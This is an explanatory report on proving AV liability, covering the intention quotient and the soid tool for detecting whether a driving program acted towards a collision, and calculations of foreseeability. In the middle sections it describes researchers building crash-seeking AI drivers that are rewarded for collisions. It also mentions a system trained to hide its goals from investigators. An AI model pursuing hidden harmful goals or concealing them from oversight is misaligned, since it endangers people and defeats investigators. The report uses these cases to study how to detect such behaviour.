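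An Australian case shows that a claimant can win without full access to the system it is challenging. The country's competition regulator accused the hotel-booking site Trivago of misleading customers into thinking it was showing them the best price. The regulator's expert did not have full access to Trivago's system, according to Snoswell and colleagues. SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* reports that the expert used test data to infer how heavily the ranking algorithm weighted payments from booking sites. The two sides' experts disagreed substantially about how much each input contributed, according to K&L Gates' *Trivago Shows you all the Different Prices* (2020), but the regulator won. Snoswell and colleagues put the eventual penalty at 44.7 million Australian dollars.

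Like a policy graph, the expert's method inferred what a system favours from what it does. The method worked because the regulator had to prove a general pattern that contradicted Trivago's advertising. A person suing over one crash has to explain a single event, and a general pattern is weaker evidence for that.

Several scholars think existing law can handle new technology. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) rejects the emerging consensus that the doctrines of negligence and design defect will fail when applied to robots. Its title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that lets a court infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general legal principles adapt to new technology better than hurried statutes do. Others disagree about particular rules. *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial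 Intelligence Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that Australia should rebuild its test for defects to fit AI.

For AVs, the first group is largely right about the elements of a claim. Courts can apply duty, breach, defect and causation to a robotaxi without attributing a mind to it. Proof is the harder problem, and the EU's presumptions are a real change from requiring the claimant to prove everything. Dickinson's preference for leaving matters to the courts also depends on enough cases reaching a judgment. Herzberg's relatives settled with Uber soon after the crash. General Motors settled with a motorcyclist who collided with one of its self-driving cars in San Francisco, even though the police had blamed the motorcyclist. *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025), an interview study of 20 Australian lawyers, academics and advocates on automated decisions, points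 to the same weakness in a class action over unlawful welfare debts. The Australian government agreed to repay more than 751 million dollars, but the settlement created no binding law.

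## How can investigators test whether a vehicle acted towards a collision?

An investigator may want to know whether a car hit someone because it could not stop, did not take them into account or drove at them, even though no court has to decide what the car intended. The maker would have different questions to answer in each case. A policy graph is little help because it covers only situations that occurred in the recordings, and crashes are rare.

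Two methods from 2023 examine the driving program itself and compare what it did with the alternatives. One measures how close the car came to driving in the way most likely to cause the collision. The other lets an investigator ask what the program would have done in situations that did not occur. Nearly the same researchers, based mainly at Graz University of Technology and Yale, developed both methods.

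### The intention quotient

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) starts from an older idea in AI research, that an intention is a set of states an agent has committed to reaching. If a car had perfect information and intended a collision, it would always choose the action that made one most likely. Real driving software has imprecise sensors and limited computing power, so the researchers measure how close it comes to always choosing that action.

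They represent the scene as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has three parts:

- a set of states, each describing the whole scene at one moment, including where the car and the pedestrian are and how fast the car is moving;
- a set of actions the car can take, such as braking, accelerating or coasting; and
- a transition function $P(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

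Only the car makes choices in this model. The chance that the pedestrian steps out, waits or turns back is part of the transition function.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The car's driving program is one policy, and many others are possible. For any state $s$, software called a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability $P_{\text{car}}$ that the car's own policy will eventually lead to a collision. It can also compute the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve, $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$. The *scope of agency* is the distance between these two extremes, and the *intention quotient* is the car's position between them:

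$$\sigma(s)=P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)$$

$$\rho(s)=\frac{P_{\text{car}}(s)-P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)}$$

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian and its own policy gives a collision probability of 0.30. The most careful policy would lower this to 0.05, and the most dangerous would raise it to 0.80. The scope is then 0.75, and the quotient is

$$\frac{0.30-0.05}{0.80-0.05}\approx 0.33$$

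The car had a lot of influence over the outcome and drove more like the careful policy than the dangerous one.

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.07. The quotient is 0.5, which looks worse, but the scope is only 0.02. The chance of a collision would have been about the same whatever the car did, so investigators can learn almost nothing from its choices about whether it acted towards one.

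A quotient of 0.33 towards a collision is also a quotient of 0.67 towards avoiding one. The two always add up to 1, as Cano Córdoba (2025) proves in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that develops the method further.

### From one moment to a whole crash

The events before a crash form a sequence of states, called a trace. For a trace $\tau$ with $|\tau|$ states, the scope is a simple average, while the quotient gives more weight to the moments when the car had more influence:

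$$\sigma(\tau)=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sigma(s)$$

$$\rho(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{s\in\tau}\sigma(s)\,\rho(s)}{\sum_{s\in\tau}\sigma(s)}$$

If a trace consisted of only the two moments above, its quotient would be about 0.34, because the second moment has little weight. Its scope would be 0.385, about half that of the first moment alone. The result therefore depends on where the investigator starts the trace. Adding several seconds in which the car could change very little would leave the quotient almost the same but reduce the scope, perhaps too far to support any conclusion.

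In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a scope of at least 0.5. If the trace meets this threshold, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Any other result is inconclusive. The thesis calls these thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, with stricter values for a criminal case than for a civil claim.

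That suggestion is an awkward fit because a standard of proof concerns how sure the court must be of a fact, while the quotient measures how dangerously the car drove relative to its alternatives. A quotient of 0.75 means that the car's collision probability lay three-quarters of the way from the safest policy's to the most dangerous policy's, not that there is a 75% chance the car was trying to hit someone. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would require more extreme driving without making the court any surer that the model of the scene was right.

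When the recorded trace is inconclusive, the method generates counterfactual traces, which are variations on the crash, and averages their results. An expert can propose the variations, such as making the pedestrian visible sooner. Software can also vary chosen features of the scene within set ranges, or look for traces whose states are mathematically close to the recorded ones. This last option needs the least expertise, but it is slow to compute, and it is hard to explain why two states count as close.

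### A pedestrian behind a truck

The case study is a simulated crash on a slippery road with a crosswalk. A parked truck hides a pedestrian, and a car hits them as they cross. The stretch of road is 60 metres long and the car's top speed is 5 m/s (18 km/h). Even this small scene has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions.

For the recorded crash, the quotient was 0.73, close to the threshold, but the scope was only 0.18, which means the car had too little control for the quotient to count as evidence. The researchers therefore varied how slippery the road was, where it was slippery, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. According to the thesis, the movements of the car and the pedestrian stay as recorded, and every variation must still end in a collision. The model checker then calculates how much influence the car would have had at each moment in the new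 conditions and how its policy would have used that influence.

The software added five variations at a time. The figures for six or more traces are averages over five runs.

| Traces, including the recorded one | Quotient | Scope | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 traces, the results passed both thresholds, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues concluded that the car showed evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian.

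This conclusion is more about the car's policy than about the crash. Multiplying the recorded trace's quotient by its scope gives the average gap between the car's collision probability and the lowest one possible, $0.73\times0.18\approx0.13$, so even the most careful policy would have reduced the risk by only about 13 percentage points on average. The evidence of intent depends on 20 invented scenes, in some of which better grip or a clearer view gave the car more control. It suggests that the policy is dangerous, but a claimant would also have to prove that the policy caused this crash, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

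The researchers also tested two other cars in the same scene.

| Car | Traces needed | Quotient | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-seeking | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Reckless | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The descriptions in the first column come from Cano Córdoba's thesis, which says that the team handcrafted both the crash and the first car. They programmed that car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, and they designed the reckless car to ignore the pedestrian's position. The results match these designs, which is encouraging, but the researchers knew the answers in advance. The thesis proposes a study comparing the results with people's own impressions of the cars. A blind test, in which one team builds cars with hidden goals and another tries to identify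 those goals, would be more useful for investigations.

The paper and the thesis both define a collision with a formula that counts one whenever the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. Read literally, this means the car has already hit a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead in its lane. The intended word is presumably "and", but even then a car that passes a pedestrian with 4 metres to spare has "collided" with them. In a real investigation, this definition would confuse near passes with collisions.

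### What the quotient depends on

Calculating the highest and lowest collision probabilities requires deciding which policies to include. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Without this restriction, a car that never moved could become the standard for careful driving, and every normal car would look worse by comparison.

The choice can change the result. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.80, the quotient was 0.33, which is inconclusive. Suppose the manufacturer persuades the investigator to exclude policies that slow to a crawl beside parked trucks, and the lowest achievable probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The quotient falls to

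$$\frac{0.30-0.20}{0.80-0.20}\approx 0.17$$

and the scope is 0.60, so the same driving now counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. But whether a careful driver should crawl past a parked truck may be exactly what the parties disagree about. The model checker computes exact probabilities, but it cannot settle that dispute.

The model of the pedestrian matters just as much. In the case study, the simulated pedestrian prefers to use the crosswalk. Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, so a model with the same preference might have given her path a very low probability and underestimated the car's influence on what happened. Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept that the method needs a correct model of everything relevant to the crash and that such models are often unavailable, but they hope realistic simulators will help.

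The method also leaves out how the car's software interpreted its surroundings. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads a 30 km/h speed limit sign as 80 and speeds up. The car seems to break the real limit on purpose, although its software is following the limit it read. The thesis defends this result on the grounds that the systematic fault is equivalent to deliberate speeding for other road users.

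That is a fair argument for taking the car off the road, but an engineer could not tell from the quotient whether to repair the sign reader or the planner. A car that keeps losing track of a pedestrian, as Uber's did in Tempe, might drive much like the reckless car in the case study and get a similar quotient.

The thesis interprets mid-range quotients as a sign of recklessness or negligence. The reckless car's 0.53 fits this interpretation, but a careful car with poor perception or several goals to balance could also score in that range. In law, negligence depends on how much care the company took, which the quotient does not measure.

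A single high quotient could reflect a brief lapse rather than a persistent pattern, so the thesis also defines *commitment*. A car is committed to a collision if, from some point onwards, its quotient stays above a chosen level for as long as the collision is possible but not yet almost certain. The thesis does not apply this definition to the case study. In 2025 Cano Córdoba still described the pedestrian scene as a "toy example" and listed testing trained driving systems in harder settings as future work.

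### Questioning the program

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, take a different approach. They compare examining a program with cross-examining a driver, and their tool, soid, lets an investigator ask three kinds of question:

- a factual question, such as whether the program decided to move;
- a "might" question, which is whether it would have moved in at least one of a range of other situations; and
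- a "would" question, which is whether it would have moved in all of them.

The investigator starts from the car's log, picks the critical moment, and changes some of the program's inputs or leaves them open. The tool then runs the program with symbols in place of the open inputs, a technique called *symbolic execution*. Where the program branches, the tool follows each path that the investigator's question allows and records the conditions that lead to it.

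Suppose a program makes a car enter an intersection if the other car is signalling right and the gap is over 2 metres, and otherwise makes it wait. The logged gap was 3 metres and the other car was signalling right, so the car entered. The investigator keeps the gap at 3 metres and lets the signal vary. Symbolic execution finds two paths, one where the signal is "right" and the car enters, and another where the signal is anything else and the car waits. Any other signal would therefore have made the car wait.

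Real programs have too many conditions to compare by eye, so soid passes them to a *solver*, which either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. Let $\varphi$ describe the situations in question, $F$ the exact situation that occurred, $\Pi$ the program's logic and $\beta$ the behaviour. A "might" question is whether some set of values satisfies

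$$\varphi\land\neg F\land\Pi\land\beta$$

and a "would" question is whether every set of values satisfies

$$(\varphi\land\neg F\land\Pi)\rightarrow\beta$$

Here $\land$ means "and", $\rightarrow$ means "implies", and $\neg F$ excludes the actual crash, so the answer concerns only the alternatives. If the answer to a "might" question is yes, or the answer to a "would" question is no, the solver also gives an example that the investigator can use to choose the next question.

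A proof from soid covers every position of another car in the range that the program can represent, which is its main advantage over ordinary simulation. An engineer who simulates 1,000 positions learns only what happens at those 1,000.

### Three cars at an intersection

Judson and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a simulated crash between two cars. An AV reaches an intersection without the right of way. The other car is signalling a right turn, so the AV drives on, but the other car goes straight and the AV hits its side. The AV is at fault because it should have given way. The investigator wants to know why it entered, and the researchers consider three possibilities:

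- A *reasonable* car relied on the turn signal, as many human drivers would.
- An *impatient* car would have gone whatever the risk.
- A *crash-seeking* car takes opportunities to cause collisions without otherwise breaking traffic rules too obviously, perhaps for insurance fraud.

The reasonable and crash-seeking cars would give the same explanation in words, that going straight was unlikely to cause a crash and so brought the car closer to its goal. Written reasoning traces could have the same problem, since the same harmless sentence can accompany very different policies.

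Two counterfactual questions should separate all three cars.

| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a different turn signal have made it stay where it was? | Yes | No | No |
| If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? | No | No | Yes |

A car with a clear chance to go first ordinarily has no reason to wait. A car acting towards a collision might wait to encourage the other driver to cross in front of it.

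To test this, the researchers trained three versions of a driving model in a simulator. The versions used the same surrounding program but were scored differently. The researchers describe the reasonable version as heavily penalised for crashing. The impatient version had no penalty for a collision, and the crash-seeking version earned 500 points for a collision and 50 for finishing its journey. The tool had access to the program and its logs but not to the simulator.

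| Question put to the program | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking | Paths | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 4 s |
| Would it move whatever the other car signalled? | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 8 s |
| The same, with a third car nearby | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 17 s |
| Would it move for any signal and any position of the other car within a range? | No | Yes | No | 19 | 166 to 220 s |

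The tool distinguished the three cars, each of which produced a different pattern. But the last question is broader than the one about arriving first. It does not specify the turn signal, so it includes situations in which the reasonable car would stop only to give way. An investigator who treated any waiting as an attempt to bait the other driver would wrongly accuse the reasonable car. Testing for baiting requires the narrower question, for which the published benchmarks give no separate results.

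Some questions took much longer to answer than others. Adding an irrelevant third car doubled the time but created no new paths. Letting one position vary over a continuous range increased the number of paths from three to 19 and took over 20 times as long on average. Rephrasing this question to ask whether the car might ever stay still gave the matching answers in 139 to 280 seconds. A few minutes is quick for a crash investigation, but these were very simple drivers at one small intersection.

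Judson and colleagues also describe a crash involving two automated systems. A turning truck hides a pedestrian from an AV. A roadside system that manages the intersection mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the AV a misleading warning. The AV later identifies the pedestrian correctly but can't stop in time. Much of the blame belongs with the roadside system if its warning made the AV brake and a correct warning would have made it brake harder. The mistake mattered much less if the AV didn't react to the warning and wouldn't have reacted to a correct one. The researchers did not run this example, but it may be more useful to a court than the search for a car that acted towards a collision, because it helps divide responsibility between two companies.

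### What the car perceived

Unlike the intention quotient, soid needs no model of how pedestrians or other drivers behave. It holds the surroundings fixed while the program makes its decision, so it can establish what the car would have tried to do but not whether a collision would have followed. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2024) note in *‘Put the Car on the Stand’*, the conference version of their paper, that the quotient needs stronger modelling assumptions than soid.

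The inputs also come from the log, which records the scene as the car perceived it. In the speed limit example, an investigator could change the recorded limit from 80 to 30 and check whether the car would have slowed down. If so, the fault is in how the car read the sign, which the investigator could not tell from the quotient.

The tool depends on an accurate log. Suppose the log of the intersection crash shows the other car signalling right when its indicator was off. The tool would correctly report that the AV reacted to a signal, even though there was none. Investigators would need video or the other car's own data to find the error.

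The tool, soid, analyses the program as it runs, including the ordinary code around a learned model. Judson and colleagues used it on an example medical program that wrongly rated a patient as low risk. The learned model was correct, but the code around it was given pounds and inches instead of kilograms and metres. It took soid about four seconds to confirm that a different weight would have changed the rating, which pointed towards the faulty input.

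In principle, an investigator could test the software from the Tempe crash in the same way, by restoring the positions it had erased and checking whether it would then have planned to brake earlier. However, Uber's driving software was far more complicated than the programs in these experiments.

### Large networks and access to code

Both methods need the driving program or an accurate copy of its policy, which an injured person usually does not have. When a car's internal workings are unavailable, Cano Córdoba suggests first estimating its goals or policy from recorded behaviour. Like a policy graph, this estimate would be least reliable in rare situations such as the crash itself. Cano Córdoba also warns that the estimate could be wrong if the system was trained to hide its goals.

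Large neural networks are a serious obstacle even when investigators have the code. In many networks, the input can switch each unit on or off, so a part with only 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ (about $2\times10^{90}$) combinations. Not all of them can occur, and specialised solvers avoid checking each one separately, but the benchmark programs had at most 19 paths. Judson and colleagues left support for deep neural networks as an open problem. Alpamayo-R1, with billions of parameters, is far larger than the benchmark programs.

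The intention quotient has a similar problem with busy streets. In the case study, the pedestrian can occupy 976 grid positions, so adding a second pedestrian to the same grid could multiply the number of states by up to 976, to more than 100 million. If the driver is a neural network, someone must also translate its decisions into a policy for at least the relevant states.

As a practical compromise, investigators can run the original software many times in a simulator and estimate the probabilities from the results. Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention one such method, statistical model checking, which needs less computation but is less precise. It would not prove how a car would have acted in every situation, but an estimate based on the real software may be more useful to an investigator than a proof about a simplified copy.

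Investigators also need confidence that they have the right program and logs. Judson and colleagues argue that a formal method is in one respect a better witness than a person, who can lie. But a company can hand over altered logs or a different version of the software. The researchers assume that both the logs and the software are authentic, and point to secure logging as one safeguard. They also assume that the program is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. If it isn't, investigators have to ask about probabilities instead.

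### Blaming the maker

Cano Córdoba and colleagues find it plausible that the makers of machines that harm people intentionally should face a higher standard of accountability than those whose machines do so negligently or by accident. Judson and colleagues give a fuller argument, based on how courts judge human drivers. A court cannot observe a driver's thoughts, so it infers the driver's purpose from the facts. An investigator could do the same for a program and then hold its *controller*, such as the developer or owner, responsible for releasing something that behaved as if it meant to cause harm.

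The comparison with a human driver on trial is limited, because finding that a car drove towards a collision does not show what the person or company on trial intended. Investigators still have to find out how the car came to drive that way. An engineer may have intended it, as in the insurance fraud example, but the car could also have learned to do so from badly chosen rewards, or a bug may have reversed the sign of a penalty.

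In the intersection experiment, someone set the crash-seeking car's reward for a collision at 500 points and left the impatient car's penalty at zero. In a real case, a record of those choices would be much better evidence against the company than any pattern of counterfactual answers. The answers would still be useful if the rewards looked harmless but the car drove dangerously, because the investigator could then ask what tests the company ran and whether those tests should have revealed the problem.

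Judson and colleagues leave open, as a policy question, how an accountability process should use a finding that a car was "reckless" or "pathological". They ask, for instance, what should happen when a software fault makes a car appear to seek crashes but the company's documents show that it wanted the car to avoid them. The company could still be liable for careless testing or a defective design, but treating it as though it had intended to hurt someone would require evidence about the people who built the car.

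## Was the harm foreseeable, and can foreseeability be calculated?

Suppose a ball rolls into a quiet street and a child runs after it into the path of an AV. Most drivers who saw the ball would expect a child to follow, so a court may ask whether the AV should have predicted this too. It may also ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen that the AV would keep driving.

A hazard can be foreseeable even if the AV's mistake that led to it was not. In a hypothetical case from Marchant and Bazzi, an AV runs a red light because it mistakes a green balloon in the background for a green light. Every driver knows that running a red light can cause a crash, but the AV's mistake is unusual, and the parties would dispute whether the maker could have foreseen it.

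A car can't be a defendant, so what the AV should have predicted matters only indirectly. Knowing this helps establish how a well-designed AV would have driven, which a claimant can then compare with how the maker's AV drove.

### Foreseeability in court

Harm is *foreseeable* if a reasonable actor in the same position would have anticipated the risk of it. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues explain in *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (2025) that the main purpose of foreseeability is to keep liability within reasonable limits. A person is negligent only if they foresaw the risk or a reasonable person in their situation would have.

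In a negligence case, foreseeability can affect duty, breach and causation. The defendant must have had reason to think of people like the claimant, and the risk must have been likely or serious enough to call for precautions. The harm must also be of the kind that made the conduct careless, as when a speeding car hits a child. A tree falling on the car would not qualify, even if the car was there at that moment only because it was speeding, since falling trees are not a reason for speed limits. Courts generally don't require anyone to have foreseen the exact sequence of events.

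Product liability also depends on foreseeability, even where courts call it strict. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law that Marchant and Bazzi quote, limits the reasonable-alternative test for design defects to "foreseeable risks of harm". The test for missing warnings uses the same phrase, and the duty to warn generally covers only risks that the company could reasonably have known about at the time of sale.

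*A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) likewise bases foreseeability on what someone could have predicted when the company created or sold the system. But a robotaxi company keeps changing its software and learning from its fleet. Waymo may not have foreseen the first time one of its cars entered a closed freeway lane. After the incidents of May 2026 and the recall that followed, it could hardly call another such entry unforeseeable, even if it still didn't know the cause.

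Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a maker could escape liability by calling a crash a "corner event", meaning an extremely unlikely one. In the balloon case, they expect a jury to hold the company responsible because, even if it could not foresee the specific situation, it released a product that it knew might behave dangerously in situations nobody had anticipated.

This is plausible as a prediction about juries, but it would be too broad as a legal test. Every AV maker knows that its cars will sometimes behave unexpectedly, so no crash caused by such behaviour would ever be unforeseeable. Several commentators take nearly the opposite view. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), they accept that interactions between the parts of a system can produce categories of harm that nobody could have foreseen.

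Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the event. A company can foresee that its car will sometimes misread a traffic light, but not that it will mistake a balloon for a green light at a particular junction. A court would probably choose a description in between, such as the risk of confusing a light with another coloured object, and then ask whether the company had tested for it. Jurors would make that choice already knowing what had happened, and Marchant and Bazzi list hindsight bias among the factors that make jurors less sympathetic to manufacturers.

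### What engineers count as foreseeable

Engineers need to know before a crash whether the harm is foreseeable. A slide in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) shows a pedestrian near a car and raises the question of whether the driver would consider that the pedestrian might jump sideways into the road at any moment. A car would eventually hit someone if it never assumed this, but it would have to drive very slowly past every pavement if it always did.

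The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in a set of common scenarios. The front car's hardest braking in the RSS formula is an assumption of this kind. If a developer assumes that pedestrians move sideways at no more than 1.5 m/s, someone standing 3 metres from the car's path needs at least two seconds to reach it. A child running at 3 m/s gets there in one second, which is outside the range the developer assumed to be foreseeable.

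Kraus and colleagues criticise this approach as rigid. They say it relies on simulation data, ignores uncertainty and applies the same limits to every event of a type. They argue that if the simulations never included a child running after a ball, the method would classify that event as unforeseeable, although any driver should anticipate it.

The criticism is fair if a company uses its limits as an excuse, but the standard sets a minimum and doesn't declare everything else unforeseeable. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (2024), also describes ways to choose values that suit the context and update them as a scene unfolds, so a developer could assume that pedestrians will move faster once a ball appears.

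A more serious limitation for accident investigations is that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, according to IEEE's working group. It would therefore help little in investigating the Tempe crash, in which the software tracked Elaine Herzberg but kept misjudging what she was and where she was going. It also does not address whether a company should have anticipated such errors.

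UN Regulation 157 (2021), which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *What collisions are reasonably foreseeable and preventable?* (2022), a presentation by de Gelder and Op den Camp of the Dutch research institute TNO, describes a way to assess foreseeability. The analyst sorts real traffic into categories such as cutting in, measures how often each occurs, and finds the range of speeds and distances common enough to count as reasonably foreseeable.

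Suppose other cars cut in front of an AV twice an hour, and one cut-in in 100,000 leaves a gap of less than 3 metres. A cut-in this close happens about once in 50,000 hours of driving. It counts as foreseeable if the threshold is one occurrence in 100,000 hours, but not if the threshold is one in 10,000. A private car driven 400 hours a year would encounter it about once in 125 years, so its driver doesn't need to plan for it. But a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving 12 hours a day, would encounter it about once a day, making it routine for the company that runs the fleet.

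To judge whether a crash was preventable, analysts compare the system with a model of a human driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that Regulation 157 provides two such models for separating preventable from unpreventable situations in three types of motorway event. If the model driver would have avoided the crash, the system should have too. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a model of a careful and competent driver in the same way when generating difficult tests, because a count of collisions mixes the system's failures with crashes that no reasonable driver could have prevented.

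De Gelder and Op den Camp show in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* that the parameters an analyst uses to describe a scenario have a significant influence on the results, and Regulation 157 does not specify these parameters. The driver models are also imperfect. When researchers replayed 38 real near-crashes with both models, the simulated drivers reacted rather differently from the people involved, and one generally braked later.

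### The new UN rules

The UN's broader rules of June 2026 come in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for places that approve vehicle types before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the US, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in this group has to start its own process for incorporating the template into national rules.

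UN News reported at the time that the new regulation would probably enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 was still not in force in early December 2026. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

The new UN rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the drafts, regulators would audit whether the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The security company AUTOCRYPT says the final version keeps the idea of preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries.

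Neither phrase is defined by a number. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass marks. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it interprets "competent and careful driver", and would not presume any one approach to be better.

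Two companies could therefore set different thresholds and both gain approval. This flexibility makes sense for a technology that is still changing, but it does not settle the question for a court. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, acknowledge that the work of turning "competent and careful" into measurable criteria is unfinished. They describe a method in which expert assessors ride with drivers and rate them, but so far it has only a proof of concept for keeping a safe distance on highways.

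### Turning foreseeability into a calculation

Kraus and colleagues also find explanations inadequate. In the child-and-ball case, input attribution might show that the AV's decision depended on the parked cars and hardly at all on the ball. A counterfactual explanation might show that the AV would have braked if the child had been visible. Someone would still have to decide whether the ball alone should have been enough to make the AV brake. Kraus and colleagues call that judgement "extremely subjective", because a person must examine the causes and decide who is responsible for them.

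Montese and colleagues criticize explanations that identify influential inputs for the same reason, but an intention value doesn't measure foreseeability either. It estimates what a vehicle is likely to do, not what the vehicle or its maker should have anticipated.

The alternative that Kraus and colleagues propose is the *Hand formula*, also called BPL. It comes from a 1947 US case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the burden of taking a precaution ($B$), the probability of harm without it ($P$), and the size of the loss ($L$). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

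$$B<P\times L$$

The inequality is easy to get backwards. *Unsettled Law* (2024), a paper on liability for generative AI, states it correctly, but its next sentence makes the developer liable when the expected loss is *less* than the burden.

Kraus and colleagues use the formula to decide whether an event was foreseeable. If the burden is lower than the expected loss, it was, and the ratio between them indicates how foreseeable. The method has four parts:

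- *A standard of reasonable behaviour.* One expert builds a set of scenarios for a type of event, such as a lane change, and another checks that the scenarios and the AV's actions in them are reasonable.
- *Burden.* The analyst takes the difference between the cost the real AV expected from its best course of action and the cost a reasonable AV would have expected from its own.
- *Probability.* Starting from a chosen moment before the crash, the analyst calculates how likely each outcome is.
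- *Loss.* A table based on insurance or legal data gives each outcome a cost.

### The child and the ball

In their example, an AV kills a child who has followed a ball into the road. In one version, the AV is speeding through a quiet neighbourhood. In the other, it is driving below the speed limit on a busy highway.

In the neighbourhood, the real AV's expected cost from travel time and safety requirements is 9,000. A reasonable AV would stop abruptly when it detected the ball, at a cost of 37,000, so the burden is 28,000. On the highway, the real AV's expected cost is 36,000. Stopping abruptly there would cause the car behind to hit the AV, perhaps killing its passengers, so the cost of stopping is 1,914,000 and the burden is 1,878,000.

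The losses are the National Safety Council's average economic costs: $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $7,100 for a crash without injury. Kraus and colleagues also use $7,100 when there is no accident, which looks like a mistake but does not affect any of the results.

For the neighbourhood, they calculate the expected loss three seconds before the crash, when the chances are 60% for a death, 25% for a serious injury and 15% for no accident:

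$$0.60\times1{,}869{,}000+0.25\times162{,}000+0.15\times7{,}100=1{,}162{,}965$$

This is about 42 times the burden, so they classify the accident as foreseeable. For the highway they use two seconds, when the chances are 45%, 15% and 40%:

$$0.45\times1{,}869{,}000+0.15\times162{,}000+0.40\times7{,}100=868{,}190$$

This is less than half the burden, so they classify the accident as unforeseeable and the AV's decision as acceptable.

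Kraus and colleagues also give the probabilities for the other seconds, so the calculation can be repeated for each of them.

| Seconds before crash | Neighbourhood: expected loss (burden 28,000) | Result | Highway: expected loss (burden 1,878,000) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7,100 | Unforeseeable | 7,100 | Unforeseeable |
| 3 | 1,162,965 | Foreseeable | 379,480 | Unforeseeable |
| 2 | 1,527,600 | Foreseeable | 868,190 | Unforeseeable |
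| 1 | 1,869,000 | Foreseeable | 1,869,000 | Unforeseeable |

One second before the highway crash, the child is certain to die. The expected loss is then 1,869,000, which is 9,000 less than the burden, so the formula classifies the death as unforeseeable. It would do so at any probability, because the expected loss can never exceed the cost of one death.

In the neighbourhood, the same accident is either unforeseeable or highly foreseeable, depending on whether the analyst starts the calculation at four seconds or three.

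Kraus and colleagues say the calculation belongs in a "zone of potential", when the AV can already predict the accident and can still prevent it, rather than at either of these moments. In the neighbourhood scenario, they choose three seconds before the accident because the AV can't predict it at four seconds and can't avoid it at two. Someone therefore has to decide when the accident became predictable before using the formula, and that decision is most of what a court means by foreseeability.

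The highway example shows how difficult the decision can be. Kraus and colleagues reject the three-second mark because the ball could have come from the car in front, so the AV doesn't predict an accident. Yet by their figures, the chance of a death at that point is 20%, which most people would consider a very good reason to slow down.

### What the formula measures

The results make more sense as answers to whether the AV should have taken the precaution. This is the question of breach of duty, which Hand devised the formula to answer. The Restatement's section on negligence, which Dickinson cites, lists the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. Foreseeability is thus an input to the calculation, mainly through the probability, and the result is a judgement about reasonable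 care.

With that change, the highway result is reasonable. An AV that sees a ball on a busy highway may foresee a child and still be right not to brake hard if doing so would probably kill its passengers. A court could excuse that decision while still finding that the child was foreseeable. One second before impact, the AV may have no useful precaution left. That is a good reason not to blame it for what it did in that second, but it doesn't affect whether the death was foreseeable.

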